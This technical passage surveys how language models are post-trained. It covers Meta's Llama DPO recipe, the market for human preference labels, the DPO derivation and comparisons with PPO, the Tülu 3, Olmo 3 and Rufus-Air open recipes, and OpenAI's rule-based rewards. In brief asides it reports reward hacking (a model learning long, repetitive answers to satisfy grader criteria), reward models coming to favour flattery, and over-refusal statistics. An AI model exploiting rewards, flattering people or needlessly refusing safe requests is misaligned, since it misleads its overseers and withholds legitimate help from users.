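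General English made up 82% of Llama 3's comparisons, coding 7%, reasoning and tool use 6%, and other languages 5%. For Llama 2, Meta published the number of comparisons in each weekly batch. The equivalent table for Llama 3 gives only percentages, so readers can't calculate how much human feedback the newer model used.

### DPO and Meta's changes to the loss

Meta had also tried PPO and similar algorithms for Llama 3. It reported that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on tests such as IFEval that measure how well a model follows precise instructions. The claim is a single sentence without figures, so it is weaker evidence than a published ablation.

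The team also had organizational reasons for its choice. In a 2024 post on Interconnects, his newsletter, Lambert quoted a member of the Llama 3 team who said the simple loop performed best, made results reproducible, and let separate groups work on coding or mathematics and feed their data into the same process. Lambert thought such choices mostly reflected a wish for simplicity, and that methods like PPO could ultimately perform better.

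DPO trains a model to make the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one, with both measured against a reference model. Meta made two changes to keep this training stable.

Meta first removed formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends a response, from the DPO loss. These tokens appear in both the preferred and the rejected response, so the loss rewards making the same token more probable in one and less probable in the other. Meta suspected that this conflict caused some models to repeat themselves at the end of a response or stop abruptly.

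Meta also added a term that rewards the model for giving the chosen response a high probability:

loss = DPO loss + 0.2 × (−log π(chosen response)).

This prevents a side effect of DPO, in which the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses can fall as long as the rejected one's falls further. In an invented example, both responses start with a probability of 0.10 under the policy and the reference model, and training lowers the chosen one to 0.05 and the rejected one to 0.01. With β at 0.1, as in Llama 3, the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.62, even though the chosen response is now half as likely. The added term rises by 0.2 × log 2, or about 0.14, so the total loss rises and training does not favor the change.

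### Llama 4 and Muse Spark

Less than a year later, Meta brought reinforcement learning back. According to its blog post *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta trained Llama 4 with light SFT, then online reinforcement learning, then light DPO. "Online" means the policy learns from responses it generates during training. Meta had found that heavy SFT and DPO could restrict the model's exploration during reinforcement learning, which hurt its reasoning, coding and mathematics.

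Meta kept SFT light by having Llama models identify easy examples, then removing more than half of the data. For Behemoth, an unfinished model with nearly two trillion parameters, it removed 95%. During reinforcement learning, it continually filtered the prompts to keep those of medium or high difficulty. If the model solves a problem on every attempt, or on none, all its attempts get the same reward, so there is no better one to reinforce. A final DPO stage dealt with problems with response quality.

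This doesn't contradict what Meta said about Llama 3, where DPO had done best at following instructions. The gains from online reinforcement learning came mainly on problems with checkable answers. But in the post, Meta gives no ablations and doesn't say what supplied the rewards. It does mention choosing prompts by how often the model succeeds in several attempts, which suggests that at least some tasks were checked automatically. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a later technical summary with a similar title, drew its account of post-training from Meta's release materials, so it is not independent confirmation.

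Meta used no data from its users for Llama 2. But according to Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, the pre-training data for Llama 4 included public posts on Facebook and Instagram and people's conversations with the Meta AI chatbot. This does not show that Meta used the conversations as preference data.

In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, departing from its open-weight strategy. *Life After Llama*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the model's size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) does describe one part of the reinforcement learning, a reward that favours correct answers and penalises long thinking. On some tests, the model first improved by thinking for longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and later improved further by lengthening its solutions again.

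The announcement does not mention preference comparisons. A reward for correctness can work without them, but Meta may have used them in other parts of post-training. Meta's longer documents, such as the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (April 2026) and the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), mainly cover tests of the finished models.

### How developers buy comparisons

Large developers usually buy comparisons from companies that recruit and manage labellers. Lambert's textbook gives a rare account of this market, based on his experience.

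The buyer first has to find a vendor with labellers available. Vendors can organize only so many at a time, and they favour customers with large budgets or well-known names. They often discount the first batches to win a customer. Lambert reports that some vendors delivered the agreed work only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. Others have advertised companies as customers without ever working for them.

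Next, the buyer and vendor agree on a schedule and on instructions, which can be long documents full of priorities and difficult cases. Buyers have to book work in high demand, such as mathematics and coding, weeks ahead, and they can't simply postpone the labelling if their model is late.

Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks long, with weekly deliveries. In the first weeks, the two sides calibrate as the buyer looks for misunderstandings in the data and corrects the instructions. The buyer usually discards a larger share of these batches than of later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model. He gives an example of a smaller contract that costs about $500,000, and larger ones can follow very different schedules.

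The buyer's training system has to be ready before the first delivery. Labellers should compare responses from the buyer's current model, so the buyer must train on each batch quickly and supply a better model for the next one. If training fails to improve the model, the contract continues, and the buyer pays for comparisons of responses from a model it doesn't trust. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that never contributed to a final model. His former team at Hugging Face tried a small paid contract and failed.

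This schedule partly explains why Llama 2 and Llama 3 went through several rounds. Lambert suggests that developers train in rounds mainly for practical reasons, because vendors deliver data in batches and a small training run shows early whether the work is on track. Developers can collect human-written examples with less time pressure, because these teach a base model directly and don't have to match the current policy.

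Lambert, an outsider, used the Llama 2 figures and rumours to estimate in 2024 that Meta had spent $10–20 million or more on preference data for its final model. Meta's own accounts of Llama 2 and Llama 3 give no total. If $10–20 million paid for as many comparisons as Llama 2 used, each one cost about $7 to $14. Christiano and colleagues estimated that the labour for their 2017 Atari comparisons cost less than a cent each, but those took only seconds, while Meta's labellers wrote prompts and read conversations. A vendor's price must also cover recruitment and management.

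Thomas Scialom, who led alignment work on Llama 3, said in an interview that Lambert quotes that he would spend "100%" of his alignment data budget on preferences instead of written examples.

Developers can also collect comparisons without a vendor. OpenAI sometimes shows ChatGPT users two responses and asks which is better. Lambert notes that a company may use such choices to train a model or only to evaluate it, and users can't tell from the screen which it is doing.

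### The labellers and the move towards experts

Touvron and colleagues found that data from different vendors could lead to markedly different model performance, and concluded that a developer needs to check the data it buys. To select labellers for Llama 2, Meta used four tests:

- a 50-minute test of grammar, reading and writing
- 42 questions on sensitive topics and ranking, plus two written responses, with a pass mark of 80% agreement with Meta's criteria
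- 31 questions on the quality of responses, of which candidates had to answer more than 26 as Meta's team had
- written responses to at least 6 of 18 prompts.

Meta therefore selected people partly for agreeing with its own researchers, as OpenAI had for InstructGPT. The appendix describing these tests does not give the labellers' number, countries or pay. Lambert gives the price of a contract but not how much of it reaches labellers.

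Labellers for Llama 2 both wrote the prompts and judged the responses. Lambert mentions an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, of whether different people should do these two jobs. Someone who wrote a prompt may favour a response that agrees with them, and the reward model could then reward flattery. But separating the jobs makes long conversations impractical, because the next message depends on which response the judge chose.

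As models improved, developers needed people with specialist knowledge, because someone who can only say which response reads better is of little help with a medical question or a hard proof. For Llama 3, Meta collected examples from linguists and native speakers, and asked people for mathematics problems that tested the model's weak points. For Muse Spark, Meta worked with more than 1,000 physicians to "curate training data" on health, which could mean writing responses, correcting them, comparing them or setting criteria for a grader. Lambert says that, apart from preferences, the main uses of human data are now writing prompts and working on tasks at the limit of what models can do.

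### What is public

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are the largest recent public collections of human preferences for training models. HelpSteer2-Preference adds comparisons to an earlier set of ratings, and HelpSteer3-Preference covers a wider range of tasks and languages. The datasets let outside researchers train a reward model on human judgments without paying for a contract. But those judgments are about other models' responses, so they can't fully replace comparisons of responses from the model a developer is training.

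According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with all its human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. One reason is that vendors' standard contracts often forbid customers from publishing the data.

Labs also rarely publish their labelling instructions. OpenAI released those for InstructGPT, which remain a popular example, and Meta published summaries of its guidelines for Llama 2. Without the full instructions, outsiders can't tell whether a model is too cautious or too wordy because labellers followed the instructions or because they expressed their own taste.

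Outsiders also don't know the ratio of human to AI judgments used to train the latest models. Many new teams skip human data and use AI feedback or an existing reward model, because contracts for human data are expensive and difficult to manage. In the 2026 podcast, Lambert guessed that the leading developers still use some human preference data, but that synthetic data has a much bigger role.

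## Direct preference optimization and open attempts to match the labs

In early 2023, comparisons were expensive and PPO was hard to run for a university group that wanted to repeat OpenAI's work with human feedback. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford University published that May, removed the need for PPO by training a policy on comparisons without a reward model or a reinforcement learning algorithm. Datasets that used a language model as the judge soon made comparisons cheap too. Meta also chose DPO for Llama 3, so for a time open research and one large developer used the same method.

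### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Rafailov and colleagues solved this formula for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

A response's reward is therefore β times the log of how much more likely the best policy makes it than the reference model does, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Nobody can compute that last term, but the Bradley-Terry rule needs only the difference between two rewards. For responses A and B to the same prompt, β log Z(x) appears in both rewards, so subtracting one from the other removes it:

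P(A preferred to B) = σ( β log [π*(A) / π_ref(A)] − β log [π*(B) / π_ref(B)] ).

DPO puts the policy it is training in the place of π* and minimizes

loss = −log σ( β log [π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] ).

This is the reward model's loss from the classic recipe, with β log (π / π_ref) in place of the score, so the policy acts as its own reward model. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that any reward function can be put in this form by subtracting an amount that depends only on the prompt, without changing the predicted preferences or the best policy.

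A long response has a tiny probability, so programs work with its logarithm, the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Here is an invented pair partway through training, with β = 0.1:

| Response | Log-probability, reference | Log-probability, policy | Change | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −120 | −115 | +5 | 0.5 |
| Rejected | −110 | −118 | −8 | −0.8 |

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so both implied rewards are 0 and the loss is −log σ(0), or 0.69. Now that the rewards differ by 1.3, the policy's predicted probability of the labeller's choice is σ(1.3), about 0.79, and the loss is 0.24. The pair's weight in the next step has also fallen, from 0.5 to 0.21, as happens in reward-model training. When Rafailov and colleagues left this weighting out, the model could degenerate.

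The derivation shows that DPO and RLHF have the same target, but not that they reach the same model from a limited set of comparisons. Most of the later argument about DPO is over whether they do.

### Why universities took it up

DPO needs only the policy, the reference model and a dataset of comparisons. It doesn't train a reward model or value function, and it avoids a slow part of PPO, generating text from the policy during training.

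In the first experiments, Rafailov and colleagues used DPO to train models of up to 6 billion parameters. On the Reddit summarization task from OpenAI's 2020 project, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. People comparing the two methods directly chose DPO's summary 58% of the time. For dialogue, however, the team couldn't get a publicly available PPO model to do better than its base model, so it used a different method as a rough stand-in for PPO. The results are good evidence that DPO worked and took little compute, but weaker evidence that it could beat PPO run by experts.

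A fixed dataset also suited groups that couldn't afford labellers. The most influential such dataset was UltraFeedback (2023), which collects prompts from several sources and responses from models of varying strength. GPT-4 scored each response on several qualities. Averaging those scores and pairing a higher-scoring response with a lower-scoring one gives about 61,000 comparisons that anyone can download.

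Training with DPO on UltraFeedback uses no human judge and no reinforcement learning algorithm, although researchers often classify it as RLHF. For this reason, Ivison, Wang and colleagues preferred the name "learning from preference feedback" in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024). In late 2025, *When Data is the Algorithm* described DPO as the most widely adopted approach to preference-based alignment and attributed this to its simplicity and efficiency.

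### What the variants change

A one-line loss is easy to modify, and researchers soon published dozens of alternatives. They fall into a few groups:

| Part of DPO that changes | Examples | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the loss | IPO, hinge loss | Penalizes the gap between the two responses differently |
| Reference model | SimPO, CPO, ORPO | Drops it; ORPO also merges preference training with SFT |
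| Form of the feedback | KTO | Uses single responses marked good or bad, so no pairs are needed |
| Trust in the labels | Conservative and robust DPO | Allows for wrong or unrepresentative labels |
| Strength of the penalty | BetaDPO | Adjusts β during training |
| Source of the responses | Online DPO | Collects new responses from the current policy |

The example pair above shows how much the form of the loss can matter. The gap between its two changes in log-probability is 5 − (−8) = 13. DPO's loss always falls as this gap grows, so training keeps widening it, though more and more weakly. IPO minimizes the squared distance between the gap and a target of 1/(2β), which is 5 when β is 0.1, so it would narrow the gap on this pair. SimPO compares the two responses by their average log-probability per token, so that length alone doesn't decide the score, and its loss includes a target margin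 by which the chosen response should score higher.

Such differences have rarely produced a reliable gain. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, using DPO and 19 alternatives with five runs each. None beat DPO by a statistically significant amount, and SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 percentage points. The test could have missed real differences, because it was made strict to allow for 19 comparisons. ORPO's average of 53.9%, for example, was not significantly better than DPO's 49.8%. Rankings from small models can also mislead anyone who trains larger ones. When the model had 7 billion parameters, SimPO came first of the five methods tested, at 85.8% against DPO's 83.9%, partly because the model trained with it formatted its answers well.

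*Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) found that IPO, CPO, KTO and ORPO did not consistently beat DPO on a different task either, writing product reviews in a particular user's style. The researchers kept DPO.

### DPO against PPO

In 2024, DPO dominated academic leaderboards, while ChatGPT and Claude were trained with methods that use a reward model. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) aims to explain this difference.

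DPO's loss can be minimized by a policy that favors a response nobody has judged. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, the reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and the third 0, and the only comparison prefers the first to the second. DPO's loss depends only on the first two, and it reaches its minimum whenever the second has a probability of 0, even if the policy gives the first 0.1 and the third 0.9. The best policy under RLHF's objective gives the third response a probability of 0 because the reference model does. Real language models don't assign exact zeros, so this case is extreme, but a milder form appeared in a small simulation, where DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23 even though it was missing from the comparisons.

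Xu and colleagues then trained Llama 2 7B on a public dataset about safety. Other models scored the results:

| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, after SFT on general instructions | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO, after more SFT on the dataset's safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, leaving out pairs with two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
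| The same, also leaving out pairs with two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Four rounds of DPO on the model's own new responses | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO, after the extra SFT | 99.6% | 4.47 |

DPO's safety problem came mostly from its training data, which compared responses unlike the model's own and included many pairs that were uninformative about safety. Training on fresh responses from the model, scored by a reward model, closed the safety gap with PPO, though PPO's models remained much more helpful. But this approach requires the reward model and text generation that DPO was meant to avoid.

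The gap between PPO and DPO was widest in competitive programming, where the feedback came from test cases. A 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% of one set of problems after SFT and 22.4% after PPO. After DPO, it solved none and often wrote meaningless code.

These experiments also show how easily PPO can fail. With small batches, PPO cut the model's success on introductory programming problems from 38.6% to 18.0%, below the 34.2% that repeated DPO achieved. Rescaling the advantages within each batch raised PPO's result to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and slowly updating the reference model raised it to 44.4%. A group that tested only the first setting would have concluded that DPO was better, and some of the early results in DPO's favour may reflect similarly weak PPO baselines.

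### Separating the algorithm from the data

Ivison and colleagues, from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, ran a cleaner comparison of DPO and PPO for general chat models. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an open model built on Llama 2, and trained it with each method on the same preference data from five datasets. PPO had the higher average score on all five, but only by 0.7 points overall. It scored 2.9 points higher than DPO on coding, 2.3 higher on safety and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness, with almost no difference elsewhere.

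Because they changed one thing at a time, their results also show how much each part of the method contributed:

| Preference training of Tülu 2 13B | Average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 56.8 |
| DPO on 2024 votes from Chatbot Arena | 51.5 |
| DPO on Anthropic's HH-RLHF | 58.1 |
| DPO on UltraFeedback | 61.0 |
| PPO on UltraFeedback, 13B reward model | 62.2 |
| PPO on UltraFeedback, 70B reward model | 62.8 |
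| The same, with extra mathematics and coding prompts | 62.4 |

Changing the dataset moved the average score by up to 9.5 points, while changing the algorithm on the best dataset moved it by 1.2 and using a much larger reward model moved it by 0.6. Human judgments are not always better training data than a model's. Training on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers vote on pairs of responses, gave a low score, mostly because safety fell from 91.8 to 58.1. The researchers suspected that the volunteers tended to prefer more toxic responses.

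When the researchers used the reward models to pick the best of 16 responses, the larger model raised the average score by 10.3 points and the smaller one by 5.8. Little of that advantage carried over to PPO, apart from a gain in mathematics. With the larger reward model and prompts from the training set of one mathematics benchmark, the score on that benchmark rose from 46% to 62%, but a broader mixture of prompts didn't improve overall performance.

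This study and the one by Xu and colleagues are consistent if PPO's advantage depends on the task. The advantage was large where an exact check supplied the reward or the compared responses were unlike the model's own, and small for general chat with good public data. Neither study tested collecting new human comparisons of each improved policy, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all done. Ivison and colleagues said they had left this for later work, and they didn't measure how much more computing PPO needed.

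*When Data is the Algorithm* supports the emphasis on data. It held the DPO procedure fixed, scored the pairs in several public datasets, and built a smaller mixture that beat the larger originals across a range of benchmarks.

### Simpler online methods

DPO does without the value function and clipping that make PPO complicated, but it also gives up training on fresh responses. A developer can avoid those complications and still train on fresh responses by using REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. REINFORCE raises the probability of a response in proportion to how far its reward exceeds a baseline, and lowers it if the reward falls short. If four responses to a prompt score 3, 1, 1 and −1, their average of 1 can serve as the baseline, so there is no need to train a value function. Training then reinforces the first response, discourages the last, and does neither to the other two.

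*Back to Basics* (2024) argued for REINFORCE-style training of language models from human feedback, and Ivison and colleagues cite it as evidence that simpler approaches work well once adjusted for language models. GRPO also relies on comparing responses within a group.

In Li's tests on small models, a version of GRPO scored 58.0% on school mathematics, compared with 54.4% for SFT and 49.1% for DPO. Most of the difference between algorithms disappeared on harder competition problems, which the models had not trained on, where all five methods tested scored within 0.54 points of one another.

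### Tülu 3

The Allen Institute for AI released Tülu 3 in November 2024. Lambert said on Interconnects that much of the aim was to beat the results of Meta's post-training of Llama 3 with a simpler process. Tülu 3 starts from Llama 3.1 base models, so differences between it and Meta's own assistants come almost entirely from post-training.

Tülu 3's training has three stages: SFT, DPO, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a term the project coined. For the DPO stage, a pool of 22 models, including versions of Llama and Qwen with more than 70 billion parameters, answered 271,000 prompts. GPT-4o scored the responses, and the team paired the best response to each prompt with a lower-scoring one. Meta's loop, by contrast, used human comparisons and ran six times.

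In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) put the cost of GPT-4o's judgments at about $10,000, or less than 4 cents per prompt. Lambert's rough estimate for Meta's human preference data was at least a thousand times higher.

The institute reported that Tülu 3 outperformed Meta's post-trained versions of Llama 3.1. Geng and colleagues also describe the Tülu 3 models as matching or exceeding proprietary models of the same size, but this is not independent confirmation because several of them work at the institute. The result is still strong evidence that, on benchmarks in 2024, a small team could match an industrial recipe without buying human comparisons. The team still relied on industry for the responses and judgments, which came from models that large companies had already trained.

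### Learning from two weak responses

Ivison and colleagues had found that the quality of the responses in UltraFeedback barely mattered as long as GPT-4 picked the better one in each pair. When they trained on 10,000 pairs from the dataset's strongest, middling or weak models, the average scores were 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5 respectively.

Geng and colleagues turned this into a hypothesis. Preference training can improve a model even when both responses are no better than its own, because it learns from the difference between them, which they call the delta. In a simple test, they used a model that wrote 5.9 bold section headings per response on average:

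| Training data | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO preferring 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO preferring 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO between responses with 3 each | 6.1 |

SFT made the model's output more like the examples. DPO trained it to add more headings, far beyond anything in the data, until nearly every word was a heading. The experiment supports the hypothesis, but it also shows that a model can extrapolate an unwanted difference just as readily.

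The effect held for useful skills. According to the slides *Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026), the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B solved 76.0% of a set of school mathematics problems. Training it to imitate a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which scored 75.7%, lowered its score to 70.3%. Training it instead with DPO to prefer that model's responses to those of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, which scored 44.4%, raised its score to 81.5%.

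Geng and colleagues then rebuilt Tülu 3's preference data without GPT-4o or any other large model. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote every chosen response, a 1.5-billion-parameter one wrote every rejected response, and nobody checked which was better. Generating the chosen responses took about 6% of the original compute. The resulting model matched Tülu 3 on 11 benchmarks. The chosen responses had to be nearly as good as the starting model's own. Once they were, the size of the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses mattered most.

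### Olmo 3

The Allen Institute used this result in Olmo 3, a family of models with roughly 7 to 32 billion parameters that it released in late 2025. Olmo 3 includes models that reason at length before answering, and its training kept Tülu 3's sequence of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

Geng and Lambert say the team fixed DPO with delta learning. The team added weak models to the pool that generated responses, used the worst response as the rejected one, and added pairs chosen by model size alone. Hugging Face arrived at a similar arrangement for SmolLM3.

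Putting a research result into a real model exposed problems that published research had not covered. Models trained on other models' text gave their name as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. Some versions did better on tests for made-up facts but seemed to make up more in use, which the slides attribute partly to a bias towards length. Choosing how to mix prompts was also baffling.

The order of the stages also mattered. One SFT model could score lower than another but be much better after DPO. Most papers on preference training start from a single fixed SFT model, so they can't detect this. In a larger organization, the people who build the SFT model may be working to raise its score even though that score is a poor predictor of results after DPO. These accounts come from people who did the work, but the slides give few measurements.

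Lambert and Finbarr Timbers, who worked together on Olmo 3, assessed it on Interconnects. Lambert called it a major accomplishment, but late and rather rigid as a reasoning model. Timbers thought it was only a few months late. Lambert said the three-stage recipe had probably brought Tülu 3 close to what the labs achieved in 2024, but no longer resembled how the labs built reasoning models and agents.

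### Rufus-Air

In September 2026, researchers at Amazon published a much longer open recipe, *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The team started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open-weight base model with 106 billion parameters, and trained it in eight stages. SFT came first, followed by reinforcement learning for reasoning, coding, following instructions, general tool use, programming as an agent and web search, and then RLHF.

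They commissioned no new human labels. The SFT data had 9 million examples from 17 public datasets, and DeepSeek, Qwen and OpenAI's open-weight models wrote many of the examples. They ordered the rewards mostly by how easily a model could exploit each one, with exact checks early and the reward model last, so that the policy had little time to learn the reward model's flaws.

For the last stage, Chang and colleagues used GRPO with a public reward model instead of DPO, so that training acted on the policy's own responses. They then looked for public preference data to supply prompts and reported three failures:

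- Anthropic's HH-RLHF prompts, used without filtering, damaged coding and instruction following.
- The prompts in NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 were more varied, but the reward model couldn't score responses to them reliably. The reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse.
- Prompts with complex instructions or agent tasks were unsuitable, because the reward model couldn't tell whether a response met all the conditions.

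In the end, the team removed HH-RLHF examples with empty or defective responses and used the remaining 75,815 prompts, ignoring the dataset's human judgments. Any human preferences reached Rufus-Air only indirectly, through the public reward model and the models that wrote its training data. At an earlier stage, when the team scored responses on optional qualities as well as required ones, the model learned to write long, repetitive answers that might satisfy more of the criteria.

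RLHF had a clear effect on open-ended writing. On Arena-Hard, where a language model judges responses, the win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% for hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% for creative writing. The finished model can be set against the developer's own post-training of the same base, and against a Qwen model of similar size whose scores its developer reported:

| Benchmark | Rufus-Air | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3.5 122B |
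|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench, precise instructions | 76.9 | 33.6 | 76.1 |
| Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | 89.1 | 55.0 | 75.2 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 53.0 | 60.3 | – |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 75.6 | 73.9 | 86.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 65.6 | 50.6 | 72.0 |
| BrowseComp, searching the web | 37.1 | 22.7 | 63.8 |

Rufus-Air beat GLM-4.5-Air on 19 of 20 benchmarks, which is impressive for a recipe built from public data. But GLM-4.5-Air was about a year old, and the Rufus-Air recipe could use public datasets and methods that had appeared since. Qwen3.5, released seven months before Rufus-Air, scored well above it on science and web search, but the two have different base models, so post-training may not explain the gap.

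The model's only loss to GLM-4.5-Air was in creative writing, where taste matters most and automatic checks help least. Chang and colleagues had not tried a reward model tuned for style, so their experiments don't show whether the lack of new human comparisons caused the loss.

This open work was also expensive. SFT alone used 512 GPUs for about 13 days, and the service that ran code for the programming agents cost around $10,000 a month to maintain. The researchers say that their order of stages worked but that they haven't shown it to be the best one.

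### Why open recipes stay simple

Lambert attributes the gap partly to the difficulty of coordinating people. He said on Interconnects that modern post-training means turning computing and data into a stream of work, and that when you do this in a complicated way, "you really are wrangling an org chart". Tülu 3 had three clear stages because the Allen Institute couldn't expand its organization as Meta could. Olmo 3 pushed the institute to the limit of what it could coordinate, and its recipe stayed similar because the organization had hardly changed.

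A large company can give mathematics, coding and search to separate teams and combine their work later, while a small one has to pass a single model through a few stages. Timbers agreed, and added from experience that a recipe can collapse if a team changes too much at once. Lambert noted that papers never state how the organization shaped the recipe, although he thinks this strongly influences how fully open work differs from industry work.

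They know the Allen Institute's work first-hand but see the leading labs only from outside. Rufus-Air is consistent with their account, since 22 people at Amazon produced an open recipe with eight stages. But it doesn't show how much organization mattered, because Amazon also had far more computing power than a university.

By 2026, most leading developers whose recipes are public had stopped using DPO, but Olmo 3 still relied on it. Lambert suspects that DPO is most useful for cleaning up a model trained on other models' text, as Olmo 3 was, and less necessary when a developer generates its SFT data with models close to its own. Although he joked that "people that use DPO will be looked down upon", he still thinks it is an efficient choice for a team starting out.

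Timbers was less sure that the evidence had settled the matter. He pointed out that NVIDIA had reported large gains from a traditional RLHF stage in Nemotron 3 Super after such stages had gone out of style. He thought some changes followed fashion more than rigorous ablations. Lambert added that the largest labs may still use such methods without saying so.

The published comparisons partly support both men. They give a reason to prefer training on fresh responses, especially for code. But in the most careful test on general chat, the choice between DPO and PPO made a difference of less than a point, while the choice of dataset made a difference of more than nine. Chang and colleagues also argued for reinforcement learning over DPO without reporting a measured difference between the two.

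## OpenAI's move to written rules as a source of reward

While many university groups were replacing PPO with DPO, OpenAI kept reinforcement learning and changed where the reward came from. From GPT-4 onwards, it added scores from language models that check responses against written rules. OpenAI first used these rules to correct what models had learned about safety from labellers. By late 2024, it was also teaching models the text of its policies.

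### GPT-4's rule-based reward models

In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI said that it had trained GPT-4 with RLHF, but that models trained this way could still give advice on committing crimes or refuse harmless requests. An early version of GPT-4, for example, wouldn't say where to find cheap cigarettes. OpenAI thought these faults could arise when its instructions to labellers were not specific enough.

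OpenAI's remedy included GPT-4 classifiers that it called rule-based reward models. Each classifier receives the policy's response, a rubric written by a person, and sometimes the prompt. It sorts the response into a category, such as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive or rambling refusal, disallowed content, or a safe answer. OpenAI used these classifications to give GPT-4 extra reward for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing requests known to be safe.

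OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. OpenAI had also changed the underlying model and added safety prompts and examples, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of the rules alone.

### How Rule Based Rewards work

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) described a later version of the method in detail in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. As an example of how labelling can go wrong, they reported that some of OpenAI's labellers ranked responses about self-harm higher if they gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere. They also thought the principles in Constitutional AI were too general, because a judge told to pick the less harmful response must decide for itself what is harmful.

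Their method has five steps:

1. Researchers write propositions, which are statements about a response that are either true or false. Examples are that it contains a short apology, that it criticizes the user's morals, or that it complies with some part of the request.
2. They write rules saying which combinations are ideal, tolerable or unacceptable for each kind of request. A request for criminal advice should get a brief refusal, a user who mentions self-harm should get an empathetic one, and a request to classify hateful text should get a full answer.
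3. A language model, the grader, answers yes or no to each proposition. Its probability of "yes" becomes a number φ, called a feature. The system also combines these probabilities into the chance that the response belongs in each class, such as "ideal" or "disallowed", and uses those chances as further features.
4. Another model writes four responses of different quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. A program then finds a weight w for each feature so that better responses get higher total rewards.
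5. During PPO, the system adds the weighted features to the ordinary reward:

total reward = reward model's score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N.

The reward model in this sum had learned from human comparisons of helpfulness, with no unsafe requests among them, so it could not tell a good refusal from dangerous help. To fit the weights, the program minimizes

loss = max(0, 1 + total for the worse response − total for the better one),

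which reaches zero once the better response leads by at least 1 point. There are so few weights that this takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

Suppose a user asks how to steal a parked car, and the grader classifies each response with complete certainty. This example uses the class weights that Mu and colleagues set by hand in one test: 1 for an ideal response, 1/3 for the right behaviour in an imperfect style, and −1 for disallowed content.

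| Response | Reward model's score | Reward from the rules | Total | Total with the weights doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, polite refusal | 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 2.20 |
| Long-winded refusal | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Working instructions | 1.8 | −1.00 | 0.80 | −0.20 |

The reward model alone would rank the instructions first. Adding the rules moves the polite refusal to first place, but the instructions still score higher than the long-winded refusal, and the loss on that pair is 1 + 0.80 − 0.43 = 1.37. Doubling the weights puts all three in the right order and cuts that loss to 0.03. In the experiments, hand-set weights generally led to more unnecessary refusals than fitted ones.

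### Rules compared with labellers' judgments

For the comparison, labellers who had worked with similar policies for months rated four responses to each safety prompt from 1 to 7. Mu and colleagues added these ratings to the reward model's training data for one model and used the rules for another. Researchers on the team judged responses for the first two columns below without knowing which model had written them. The last column shows automatic scores on unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations.

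| Training | Responses free of unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | WildChat responses free of unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% |
| With labellers' safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| With rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% |

The paper's main measure, F1, combines the first two columns with equal weight. It was 97.1 for the model trained with rules and 91.7 for the model trained on labellers' ratings. But the latter was the safest of the three models, so a developer who worried more about unsafe answers than needless refusals could reasonably prefer it.

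The labellers' data also needed repair, because the first model trained on it refused every safe request in the test. Only a third of the safe prompts had an example of a bad refusal, so most refusals in the reward model's training data were rated highly. The researchers fixed this by inserting refusals by hand, and the table shows the results after that fix. Better data might have narrowed the gap further. With rules, though, the team could have corrected such a mistake without collecting any labels, because the grader penalizes a needless refusal whenever the policy produces one.

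### Deliberative alignment

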